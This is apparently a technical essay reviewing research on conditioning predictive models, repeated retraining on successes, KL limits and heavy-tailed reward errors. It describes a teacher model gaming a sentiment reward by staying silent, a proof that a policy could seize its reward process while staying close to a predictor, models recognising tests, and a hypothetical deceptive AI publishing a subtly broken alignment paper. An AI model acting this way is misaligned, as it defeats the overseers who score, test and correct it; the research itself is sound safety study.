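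Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far a model can fall short of the score one requests. Suppose the game lasts H steps, each worth at most 1 point, and departs from its usual response to a move with probability at most ε. If a share α of the records reach the requested score, the average shortfall is at most

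ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

When the game is fully predictable, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested score. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the bound is 0.4 points if half of the records reach that score. If only 1% do, the bound is 10.2 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the points available in the game.

For a score that no record reaches, α is zero and there is no guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that their model could sometimes exceed the best score in its data, for example in the game Seaquest. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, training does not constrain what a model does when asked for such a score.

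Even a score that does occur may be the wrong one to condition on. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which one slot machine reliably pays about 0.9, while 99 others average 0.5 and mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The reliable machine pays more than 0.8 in 92% of plays, and a typical volatile one does so in 30%, so conditioning on a payout above 0.8 favours the reliable machine. For payouts above 0.99, the figures are 1.5% and 6%, so conditioning on a payout that high favours the volatile machines, even though they pay less on average.

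Decision transformers also have trouble combining the good start of one game with the good finish of another. In the usual set-up they can do no better than the best single recorded game. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, partly fix this by requesting, at every step, the highest score that any recorded game achieved from the current position. They prove that the model then does at least as well as under any request of the usual kind.

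These methods all learn from a fixed set of records. Participants in the forum discussion also mentioned a scheme in which the model plays, learns from its own games and plays again, so that no single request has to be extreme. In the three-card game, repeating this process still produces an optimal player.

### Three cards

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

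In a group of 80 people who choose every card at random, 40 open with a heart, and 20 of them win. The other 40 open with a diamond, and only the 10 who go on to play two more diamonds win. Of the 30 winners, 10 opened with a diamond, so a model that has learned to predict these players opens with a diamond only a third of the time when conditioned on winning.

When the model opens with a diamond, it always wins, because every winner who opened with a diamond played two more. It would do best to open with a diamond every time, but it doesn't, because its probabilities describe random players, most of whom spoil a diamond opening by playing a heart later. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the model chooses its current move as if a weaker player were going to make the later ones. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the prediction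 is already perfect.

The conditioned model opens with a diamond in a third of its games and wins all of them. It wins half of the rest, so it wins two thirds of its games overall. Half of those wins opened with a diamond, so if we retrain the model on the wins from many games, it will open with a diamond half of the time. The table shows the results of repeating this process.

| | Odds of opening with a diamond | Games won |
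|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 38% |
| Round 1 | 1:2 | 67% |
| Round 2 | 1:1 | 75% |
| Round 3 | 2:1 | 83% |
| Round 4 | 4:1 | 90% |
| Round 9 | 128:1 | 99.6% |

The first round of conditioning makes the opening worse, because diamond openings win half as often as heart openings among random players. It also corrects the later cards. From then on, diamond openings win twice as often as heart openings, so the odds of a player opening with a diamond double every round.

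Douglas and colleagues measure a player's incoherence by how much another round of conditioning would change it, expressed as a KL divergence summed over all positions. The incoherence is 1.4 nats for the random players, 0.06 after one round of conditioning and 0.03 after four, counting only positions from which a win is still possible.

They prove that the same thing happens in any game that has finitely many positions and moves, lasts a fixed number of steps and ends in a win or a loss. If the original player gives every move a nonzero probability in every position, repeated conditioning on winning converges to an optimal player. The proof works backwards from the last move, where each option has a fixed chance of winning, so conditioning gradually settles on the best one. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the options at the move before it have nearly fixed chances of winning too, and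 the same argument applies, and so on back to the first move.

The theorem also covers games of chance, because retraining uses real games, in which gambles fail at their true rate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which 1% of the recorded players choose a move that wins 99% of the time, and everyone else chooses one that wins 1% of the time. The two groups produce equal numbers of winners, so a model conditioned on winning chooses the good move only half of the time. After a second round, it chooses the good move 99% of the time.

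But repeated conditioning only maximises the chance of whatever counts as a win. In the earlier example, a model could keep 1 point or bet on a one-in-ten chance of 5. The model ends up always keeping if a win is defined as at least 1 point and always betting if it is defined as 5 points, and further rounds will not change that.

### Many rounds as one update

For a choice with only one step, there is a simple formula for the result of any number of rounds. Let base(a) be the original probability of an option a, and win(a) the chance of winning with it. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a win multiplies the probability of each option by win(a) and rescales. With no later moves to improve, win(a) is the same in every round, so after k rounds

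probability of a = base(a) · win(a)^k / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is what a single update would give if the evidence were k separate wins with the same option.

The formula also fits the card game if we treat the whole sequence of cards as one choice. Three diamonds have a base probability of 1/8 and always win. The four sequences that open with a heart have a combined probability of 4/8 and win half the time. After k rounds, the odds of three diamonds against a heart opening are 1 to 4 · (1/2)^k, which gives 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1 for rounds 1 to 4, as in the table. So the model after round 4 is exactly the random player conditioned on its sequence of cards winning four times out of four.

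Since win(a)^k equals exp(k · ln win(a)), the formula is also the target distribution of KL-penalised reward training, with ln win(a) as the reward and β = 1/k. Each further round of conditioning weakens the penalty, which approaches zero as k grows.

At every stage, therefore, the player has the same distribution as a random player under some condition. For the perfect player, the condition is that all three cards are diamonds. This is true of 1 random player in 8, so perfect play is only 2.1 nats from random play. In a longer game, perfect play can be astronomically unlikely under the base model. If it required one particular choice out of ten at each of 40 moves, it would be 92 nats from random play. No one could find it by filtering random games, but many rounds of modest conditioning might reach it.

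The same arithmetic weakens the case for quantilisation. Sampling from the best tenth of outputs makes any output at most ten times as likely. If developers retrain the model on that tenth and repeat the process, the limit rises to a hundred times after the second round and a thousand after the third. Bleach, which had the highest rating and originally appeared in 1 reply in 1,000, could then be all that the model recommends, even though each round selected only the best tenth of the model's existing outputs.

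### Where conditioning becomes reinforcement learning

Russo proves that REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, is a special case of repeated conditioning when the reward is a win or a loss. REINFORCE plays some games and adjusts the parameters to make the moves in the games it won more likely. Lost games get zero reward, so they have no effect. Next-token training on the wins adjusts the parameters in the same direction. Only the step size differs, because REINFORCE averages over all games and next-token training averages over the wins alone.

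This is true as long as the games come from the current model. If developers keep training on the same batch, the model moves away from the player that produced the games, and training pulls it towards that player conditioned on winning. The two methods therefore differ in how often the model plays new games. We call the procedure reinforcement learning if the model plays new games after every small adjustment, and conditioning if it finishes learning from one large batch before playing the next. Developers use both on problems with checkable answers.

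So the researcher in the forum discussion was largely right that imitating a model's own best outputs is a step of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training on outputs selected for high reward essentially the same as a direct reinforcement learning update. Repeated conditioning may even be less restrained than reward training with a fixed β, which stops at an optimum. Each new round of conditioning starts from the latest model, and nothing pulls it back towards the original.

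Russo describes a single round of conditioning as cautious. It can never lower the chance of winning, and how far it changes the player depends on how much the choice of move affected the outcome. For example, random players win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart. These chances have a mean of 3/8 and a standard deviation of 1/8. The standard deviation is a third of the mean, and according to Russo's theorem the relative gain from changing the opening is the square of that ratio, or 1/9. If all later cards stayed random, the new opening would raise the share of wins from 37.5% to 41.7%, which is one ninth more.

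When all moves are about equally good, a round of conditioning changes the model's choices very little. With two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round leads the model to choose the better machine 50.5% of the time. Reaching 99% would take 230 rounds, by the formula above.

This caution disappears when only a rare option succeeds. If a faulty rater approves only of bleach, one round of conditioning raises bleach from 1 reply in 1,000 to every reply. Russo's guarantee still holds, because it concerns the measured criterion and the rater now approves every reply. Russo treats the gap between that criterion and the true goal as a separate risk.

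The theorems also assume exact updates, which would require unlimited data. If only ten random people play the card game, there is a 26% chance that none of them plays three diamonds. A model that copied the winners exactly would then always open with a heart and win half of its games, and further rounds would not change this. Russo points out that repeated conditioning has no built-in exploration and could get stuck like this, and lists its convergence as a question for further work.

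### Noughts and crosses, and a padlock

Douglas and colleagues tested repeated conditioning in noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. Then they trained it on those games and repeated the process. A win scored 1 point and a draw half a point. When it moved first, the conditioned model averaged 0.71 before retraining, 0.82 after one round and 0.83 after two. Its average when moving second also improved, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games it was retrained on.

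The model improved, but only modestly, since a perfect player who moves first would score close to 1 against random moves. Its incoherence did not decline. When it moved first, the divergence between its play with and without the condition was 4.5 at the start and 4.6 after two rounds. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it, but two rounds on a children's game are weak evidence about how quickly larger models would approach optimal play.

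Retraining also corrects a different error, which Ortega and colleagues called auto-suggestive delusion in 2021. A predictor often learns from people who knew something that the record leaves out. When it generates text, it treats its own words as evidence of such knowledge. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In ordinary text, a name usually appears because the writer knew it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

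To measure this, they built a game in which a player sets 15 switches to match a secret code and open a lock. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had finished. When the model played, it guessed the last five digits and confidently predicted that the lock would open. After training on its own games, including the failures, its error in predicting whether the lock would open fell from 1.39 nats to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16% to 17%. It had learned that its guesses were unreliable. That is valuable in itself, but a system that accurately predicts the effects of its actions is also better equipped to plan.

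### What kind of program plays the diamonds

As in the Paris example, different kinds of program could produce the same output distribution. A program that always plays a diamond needs no search and no representation of winning, so perfect play in this game is not evidence of an optimiser. But a model that has only learned to predict may still search. A small table can hold the whole strategy for three cards, whereas predicting the moves of chess players who almost always win may require working out what each move leads to.

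Retraining a language model on its own output raises another concern, because after the first round the text it learns to predict comes from an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this makes the model more likely to predict AI systems instead of people. They add that it might predict itself, in which case its predictions can become self-fulfilling. The safety argument for conditioning depends on human text, and each round of retraining replaces some of that text with AI output.

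Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep the flaws that retraining removes. A model that chooses each move as if a weaker player will take over tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, including harmful plans. Developers could design training data to make a model underestimate what it can achieve. But the model would handle useful plans just as badly, and anyone who later retrained it on its own successes would undo the protection.

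## A teacher trained to please its student, and why staying close to a predictor did not help

Repeated conditioning can move a model any distance from its base model in small steps. An obvious safeguard is to cap the total distance, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* on a language model playing a teacher. They rewarded the model when its student sounded happy and let it move at most 10 or 20 nats from the base model over a whole conversation, and it learned to say nothing.

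### The silent teacher

Mixtral-8x7B, a base model then close to the state of the art, played the student. The teacher was the same model with a small trainable network on top that adjusted its token probabilities. A sentiment classifier scored each reply the student finished from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the scores added up until the conversation reached 256 tokens.

An ordinary KL penalty did not work because the reward outweighed it when the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore fixed a KL budget for each conversation and had the network set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

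An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, less than a cheerful reply, but it uses hardly any tokens. If an exchange with words takes 50 tokens and an empty one takes 10, a conversation with room for 5 exchanges with words, worth at most 5 points, has room for 25 empty ones, worth 12.5. The teachers with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

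Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty exchanges, the base model assigns high probability to more of them, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. The teachers limited to 10 nats came close to that limit in the same way, but it was too tight to allow the change of spacing, and they did not always keep the conversation empty.

Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat teachers in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than that of the 20-nat teachers in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat teachers to the 20-nat ones in 82.3%. The tighter cap therefore did less damage, but it still left the teacher clearly worse than the base model. A 10-nat cap could also have allowed an unusually patient teacher, because a KL penalty limits how much a model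 changes but not the direction of the change, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out.

The team then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the budget the same, which halved the average allowance per token. Even with this smaller allowance, empty replies after further training were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The switch to silence uses up budget only once, and a longer conversation gives the teacher more time to stay silent afterwards. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence, because the divergence per token can look reassuringly small.

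### Ten nats, or 1 in 22,000

Conditioning a model on an event gives it a KL divergence from the base model equal to minus the logarithm of the event's base probability. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore enough to condition on an event that the base model produces once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from real people, although it was never more than 10 nats from the base model.

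The figure of 22,000 applies only to a teacher that is silent in every conversation. If a teacher is silent in nine conversations out of ten, 10 nats are enough for behaviour with a base rate of about 1 in 96,000. If it is silent in half of them, 10 nats are enough for a base rate as low as 1 in 2 billion. We can conclude that the teacher was further than 10 nats from people only if real teachers are silent even more rarely than these rates. It seems likely that they are silent in fewer than 1 in 96,000 conversations, but nobody knows whether they are silent in fewer than 1 in 2 billion.

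Mixtral also learned from documents rather than recorded lessons. Some documents contain dialogue templates and worksheets with blank lines, so part of the probability it gave to silence may have been accurate prediction of its data. In that case, the trained teacher may have been fully a conditioned predictor, correctly continuing a half-empty form, but this would not have helped the student.

### Close to a model of people, far from people

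KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two places each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues show that two distributions can both be arbitrarily close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other.

Suppose real teachers never stay silent for a whole lesson, but the base model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has not seen enough lessons to rule it out. The base model is still an excellent model of real teachers, since their divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. A trained model that copies the base model exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it, but an infinite divergence from real teachers, because it sometimes does something they never do. With a divergence of 2.8 nats from the base model, the trained model could be silent in half of its lessons.

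Next-token training and the penalty in reward training measure KL divergence in opposite directions. Next-token training reduces KL(people, base), which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something people wrote, but hardly at all for giving small probabilities to things nobody writes. The penalty in reward training is KL(trained, base), which allows the trained model to produce those things because the base model gives them some probability.

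Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, a trained model could move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action even if the base model never takes it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even when the base model imitates people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out anything impossible under the base model, but a good predictor gives almost everything some probability.

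### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

A predictor trained on years of human behaviour has no data on what people do in a situation that has never occurred. The data fit both the hypothesis that people will carry on as before and the hypothesis that they will start doing whatever maximises some score. A careful predictor assigns more probability to the first because it is simpler, but the second is only slightly more complicated, so it keeps some probability. An optimiser can therefore behave normally until the new situation arrives and then act as the second hypothesis predicts, and its penalty for diverging from the predictor is fixed in advance.

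The theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method from the 1960s that no computer can carry out exactly. The method considers every computer program that could have generated the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict the data well gain weight relative to the others.

Let ξ be this predictor, h the history so far, U the score that an agent maximises and E an event that has just occurred for the first time. Let v be any expected score below the best achievable one, and let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Define

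L = K(U) + K(E) + K( v · ξ(h) ) + d

where d is a small constant that covers the code for a search and a few conditional statements. The third term is there because the search needs this number in order to know when to stop. The theorem states that some policy π achieves an expected score above v and stays close to the predictor. From its proof one gets

KL(π, ξ) ≤ L bits

where one bit is 0.69 nats. (The paper states the result with a looser constant.) The proof has four steps:

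1. For each program p that predicts people, there is a program p′ that makes the same predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts the actions of π. It is at most L bits longer, so it starts with at least 2⁻ᴸ times the weight of p.
2. Until E occurs, p and p′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
3. When E occurs, programs that expect π therefore hold at least 2⁻ᴸ of the total weight.
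4. The predictor thus gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of the ratio never exceeds L bits, and neither does its average.

If L is 100 bits, for example, switching to π adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence, however long π then runs. Over a million tokens, that is about 0.00007 nats per token.

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. More data only makes it slightly harder to find a simple event that has not happened yet. For example, "the ten-trillionth step" takes few words to describe, and there will always be another such step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

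The result is alarming if the highest scores come from harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider a capable agent that could seize control of the process that issues its reward. A KL limit might not prevent this, even if nobody in the training data would do so. But the theorem shows only that a policy of this kind exists with a small KL divergence from the predictor, not that training would find it. Trial and error in familiar situations gives no direct feedback on what a model will do after an event that has not yet occurred.

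The silent teacher supports part of the argument by showing that reward training can find a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever display, and can make it common for a modest one-off penalty. However, the theorem also relies on high-scoring policies being simple because a short program can specify "maximise this score". Silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Solomonoff predictor. In the 2025 conference version, Cohen and colleagues still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. With six usable runs and one opening transcript, the experiment is best read as showing that the mechanism can occur, and it provides little evidence of how often it does.

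### When a very high score means a scoring error

Conditioning on a high score can fail even if the base model matches people perfectly, because the score itself contains errors. How badly it fails depends on how common very large errors are. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but some people are a million times as rich. Height has a light tail, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

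Suppose the quality of a base model's replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer measures quality exactly, except that a fault adds a bonus to the scores of 1 in 1,000 replies. The bonus is at least 1 point and exceeds x points in 1/x³ of these cases, so 1 fault in 1,000 adds more than 10 points. The table shows the results of filtering the base model's replies by score.

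| Score required | KL from base model | Replies with a scoring fault | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 nats | 0.1% | 0 |
| Above 2 | 3.8 nats | 1% | 2.4 |
| Above 3 | 6.5 nats | 7% | 3.2 |
| Above 4 | 9.7 nats | 47% | 2.8 |
| Above 5 | 11.4 nats | 97% | 0.9 |
| Above 10 | 13.8 nats | almost 100% | 0.3 |

At first, a stricter filter selects better replies. But about 3 replies in 10 million have a quality above 5, while 80 in 10 million have a bonus above 5, so beyond a certain point the filter mostly selects faults. Every row is an exact conditional of the base model and involves no agent or training.

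*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If errors in the score are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of the base model as the required score rises. If the errors are still independent but their tail is light enough, average quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

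A KL penalty does not prevent this. With the faulty scorer above, a model could trigger a bonus of more than 1,000 points in 1% of its replies and otherwise copy the base model. Its average score would rise by about 15 points, and it would be only 0.22 nats from the base model. If it instead triggered a bonus of more than 100,000 points in 1 reply in 10,000, its average would rise by the same amount and it would be only 0.003 nats away. If the chance of a bonus fell exponentially with its size, both models would be about 10 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have a heavy upper tail, a model can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. The target distribution also does not exist in that case, because Z, the total by which it has to be divided, is infinite.

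Real reward models seem less prone to this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of texts with two open reward models and found that the rewards were roughly light-tailed, although the result for one model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have increased the divergence from the original model by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rare sequences with enormous rewards.

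Even when a scorer's errors are light-tailed, heavy optimisation can fail to improve quality if the errors depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad replies but very noisy for mediocre ones. Filtering for extremely high scores then selects mediocre replies whose scores are far too high. They suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why other researchers have seen quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed.

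*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two forms of dependence between quality and error, again by conditioning on ever higher scores. When both follow bell curves and quality varies more, quality keeps rising whatever the correlation between them. When errors have a heavy tail and the largest ones come with the worst outputs, quality falls to its minimum. The conditioned model is then worse than the base model, as also happened with the teacher.

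Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the unlimited gains. This suits many tasks, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose designers do want it to take rare, enormous losses into account. Another option is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under a KL penalty, quality as measured by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalises outputs that become many times as likely as before, quality rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a model learned to write token sequences that exploited a reward model's weaknesses, so the tails in that test were not artificial.

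The strictest Rényi penalty depends only on the largest factor by which any output becomes more likely, which quantilisation also limits. The theorem about Solomonoff induction would still hold under this penalty. Step 4 of the proof shows that no sequence of actions is more than 2ᴸ times as likely under π as under the predictor, so no Rényi penalty on π can exceed L bits.

### A predictor that asks for help

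Cohen and colleagues propose to change the predictor instead. They build on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which introduces a predictor that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person what to do.

Suppose two models of a cleaning expert are plausible. One assigns a 70% probability to the expert recommending salt and 30% to vinegar. The other assigns 60% to salt, 35% to vinegar and 5% to bleach. Averaging the two would give bleach 2.5%, which an optimiser could amplify. Taking the lower probability for each option instead gives 60% for salt, 30% for vinegar and 0% for bleach, and the system asks the expert in the remaining 10% of cases. Since bleach has a probability of zero, a model that recommends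 it with any probability above zero incurs an infinite KL penalty.

This restores the missing link between the predictor and people. As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the minimum is never higher than the person's real probability. Lowering the base probabilities can only raise the divergence from them, so

KL(trained, cautious predictor) ≥ KL(trained, people)

and a model within 10 nats of the cautious predictor is within 10 nats of real people. The programs p′ that switch to another policy after some event do no harm here, because adding a model to the plausible set can only lower the minimum. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set with high probability, provided that it was among the candidates to begin with and the threshold for plausibility is low enough.

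A low threshold keeps more models in the set, so the system asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate how often with an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients, any of whom leaves if the choices stop matching their tastes. The system started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request from a client, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of requests. No client left in any of 20 runs. The simulated world had only three clients and four yes-or-no choices per restaurant.

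They also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so asking becomes rarer over time. A system that asks with probability 1/√t at step t meets this condition, but it still asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stops asking altogether.

Nobody knows how to build such a predictor at the scale of a language model. A handful of separately trained models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), describes a related but more practical method. It draws an output from one of several models and tends to reject it if the other models assign it a much lower probability. After R rejections it gives no answer. If s of the models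 are safe, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of those s models, and the user doesn't need to know which ones they are.

The chance of getting an answer depends on how much the models overlap. With an overlap of 10%, ten attempts produce an answer 65% of the time. Thirty attempts raise that to 96%, but they also triple the bound on risk. With an overlap of 0.1%, ten attempts produce an answer only 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are so many ways to word the same reply.

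Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) describes a simulation in which the best policy answers 46.9% of questions. A model trained with a penalty for errors lost all of that policy's benefit, despite a KL penalty. However, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can avoid irreversible mistakes and still earn a high reward, so a cautious system can in principle be useful.

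Abstaining does not correct scoring errors. It keeps a trained model close to how people write, but people occasionally write text that a faulty scorer overrates. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, the model can gain reward by exploiting such texts even when they are very rare. A developer would also need a bounded reward or a stricter penalty.

Staying close to a predictor also makes an agent less capable. When the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot do. Another replied that a system able to extrapolate from past rewards can probably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would be in a new situation. The first answered that rewards extrapolate further, because we would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved some steps that no person would think of taking. Cohen and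 colleagues accept that their approach gives up some performance and still hope for results that are "decently-superhuman". But a cautious predictor of today's malaria researchers would have to stop and ask those same researchers wherever they might disagree about the next step.

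## Asking for a finished solution to the alignment problem

A predictor of today's malaria researchers produces only what those researchers would write. Hubinger and colleagues hope to get further by predicting researchers in more favourable circumstances. In their main example, developers give a strong predictor the title of a paper that solves the AI alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) and let it write the rest. If the most likely reason for such a paper to exist is that people solved the problem, an accurate prediction of the paper contains a solution. This can go wrong even with a perfect predictor and no reward training.

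### What GPT-3.5 wrote under the title

The first attempt used the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" as a prompt for text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF. The model wrote that no single solution exists, then gave general advice about defining a system's goals. This was a good prediction, since an article with that title was very unlikely to contain a solution at the time.

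Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, which refers to the Alignment Research Center, an alignment research group. This time the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution, including principles and strategies, though the passage gives none of them. The prefix did not seem to work on davinci, the base model. They concede that they know only that they obtained an article that claims to solve alignment.

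Both models are long obsolete, but the prefix worked much as the handbook title did in the wine-stain example.

### What else could explain the paper

Since the prompt is only an observation conditional, the predictor has to infer what happened in the world to produce the paper. Whoever writes the prompt doesn't choose that explanation. The inference can run backwards in time. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably in the ground today. The inference also depends on what information the predictor already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer a wish to be near family, while a model with the information that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

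When developers condition a predictor on a paper that appears to solve alignment, they want the paper to exist because people solved the problem, but it could also be a joke. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or an April Fools' post. Developers can make a joke less likely by conditioning on more observations, such as seeing the post on several days, news reports about it, or endorsements cryptographically signed by known researchers. They could also attach the true date and web address to every training document, then condition on an address they trust. Hubinger and colleagues expect such measures to solve this problem in the long run.

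Asking a predictor for research from the future makes it more likely to produce fiction. When asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, text-davinci-002 often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. A request for alignment research from 2050 would therefore probably produce a present-day author's idea of 2050. Training on documents in order of date might teach a model to predict the real future, because at every point in training it would have seen only earlier documents.

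If the observation is unlikely enough, the best explanation may be that someone made it up to see how a model would continue it. An accurate prediction might then be more of the prompt. Disguising the prompt is difficult because some things are much easier to check than to fake, such as two numbers that multiply to a given 617-digit number. Hubinger and colleagues therefore put more hope in a model that recognises the prompt and still predicts what would follow if the observation were real. They regard getting a model to do this as a problem of usefulness more than safety, and one that companies have to solve anyway.

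Models have since become good at noticing staged conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests of AI systems and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, for instance whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. When a test transcript was compared with a real one, a model's answers ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

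These models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unasked. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones in all six models studied. The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. A forged news report differs from a test conversation, but developers who forge one should not count on a strong model believing it.

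### The likely author of a famous proof

The paper might also have an AI author. text-davinci-002 ended an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. This is weak evidence, because fine-tuning may have taught the model to describe itself that way. Hubinger and colleagues use chess to make the general point. In 1990, a superb game implied two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

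The same thing happened quickly in mathematics in 2026. In mid-August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from five well-known lists that mathematicians had solved with AI that year. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces much of the announcement, in which Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising analogy, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library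 certified the proof a day later. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

A predictor trained on text from late 2026 and asked for a proof of a famous conjecture should therefore give most of its probability to an AI author or a person working with AI, but keep some for people working without it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that, hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof of the same hypothesis without AI. His draft is about 900 pages long and unfinished.

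The safety argument depends on the model predicting people rather than AI systems, so the same request for brilliant research has become riskier since 2023. Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but there is no comparable way to check a solution to alignment.

### One in a million

The dangerous case is an AI that has its own aims and wants to mislead the people who query predictors. It would only need to publish a convincing paper whose method fails in a way that serves those aims. The danger arises if the predictor gives some probability to such an AI existing, even if none does and the training data contains none of its writing.

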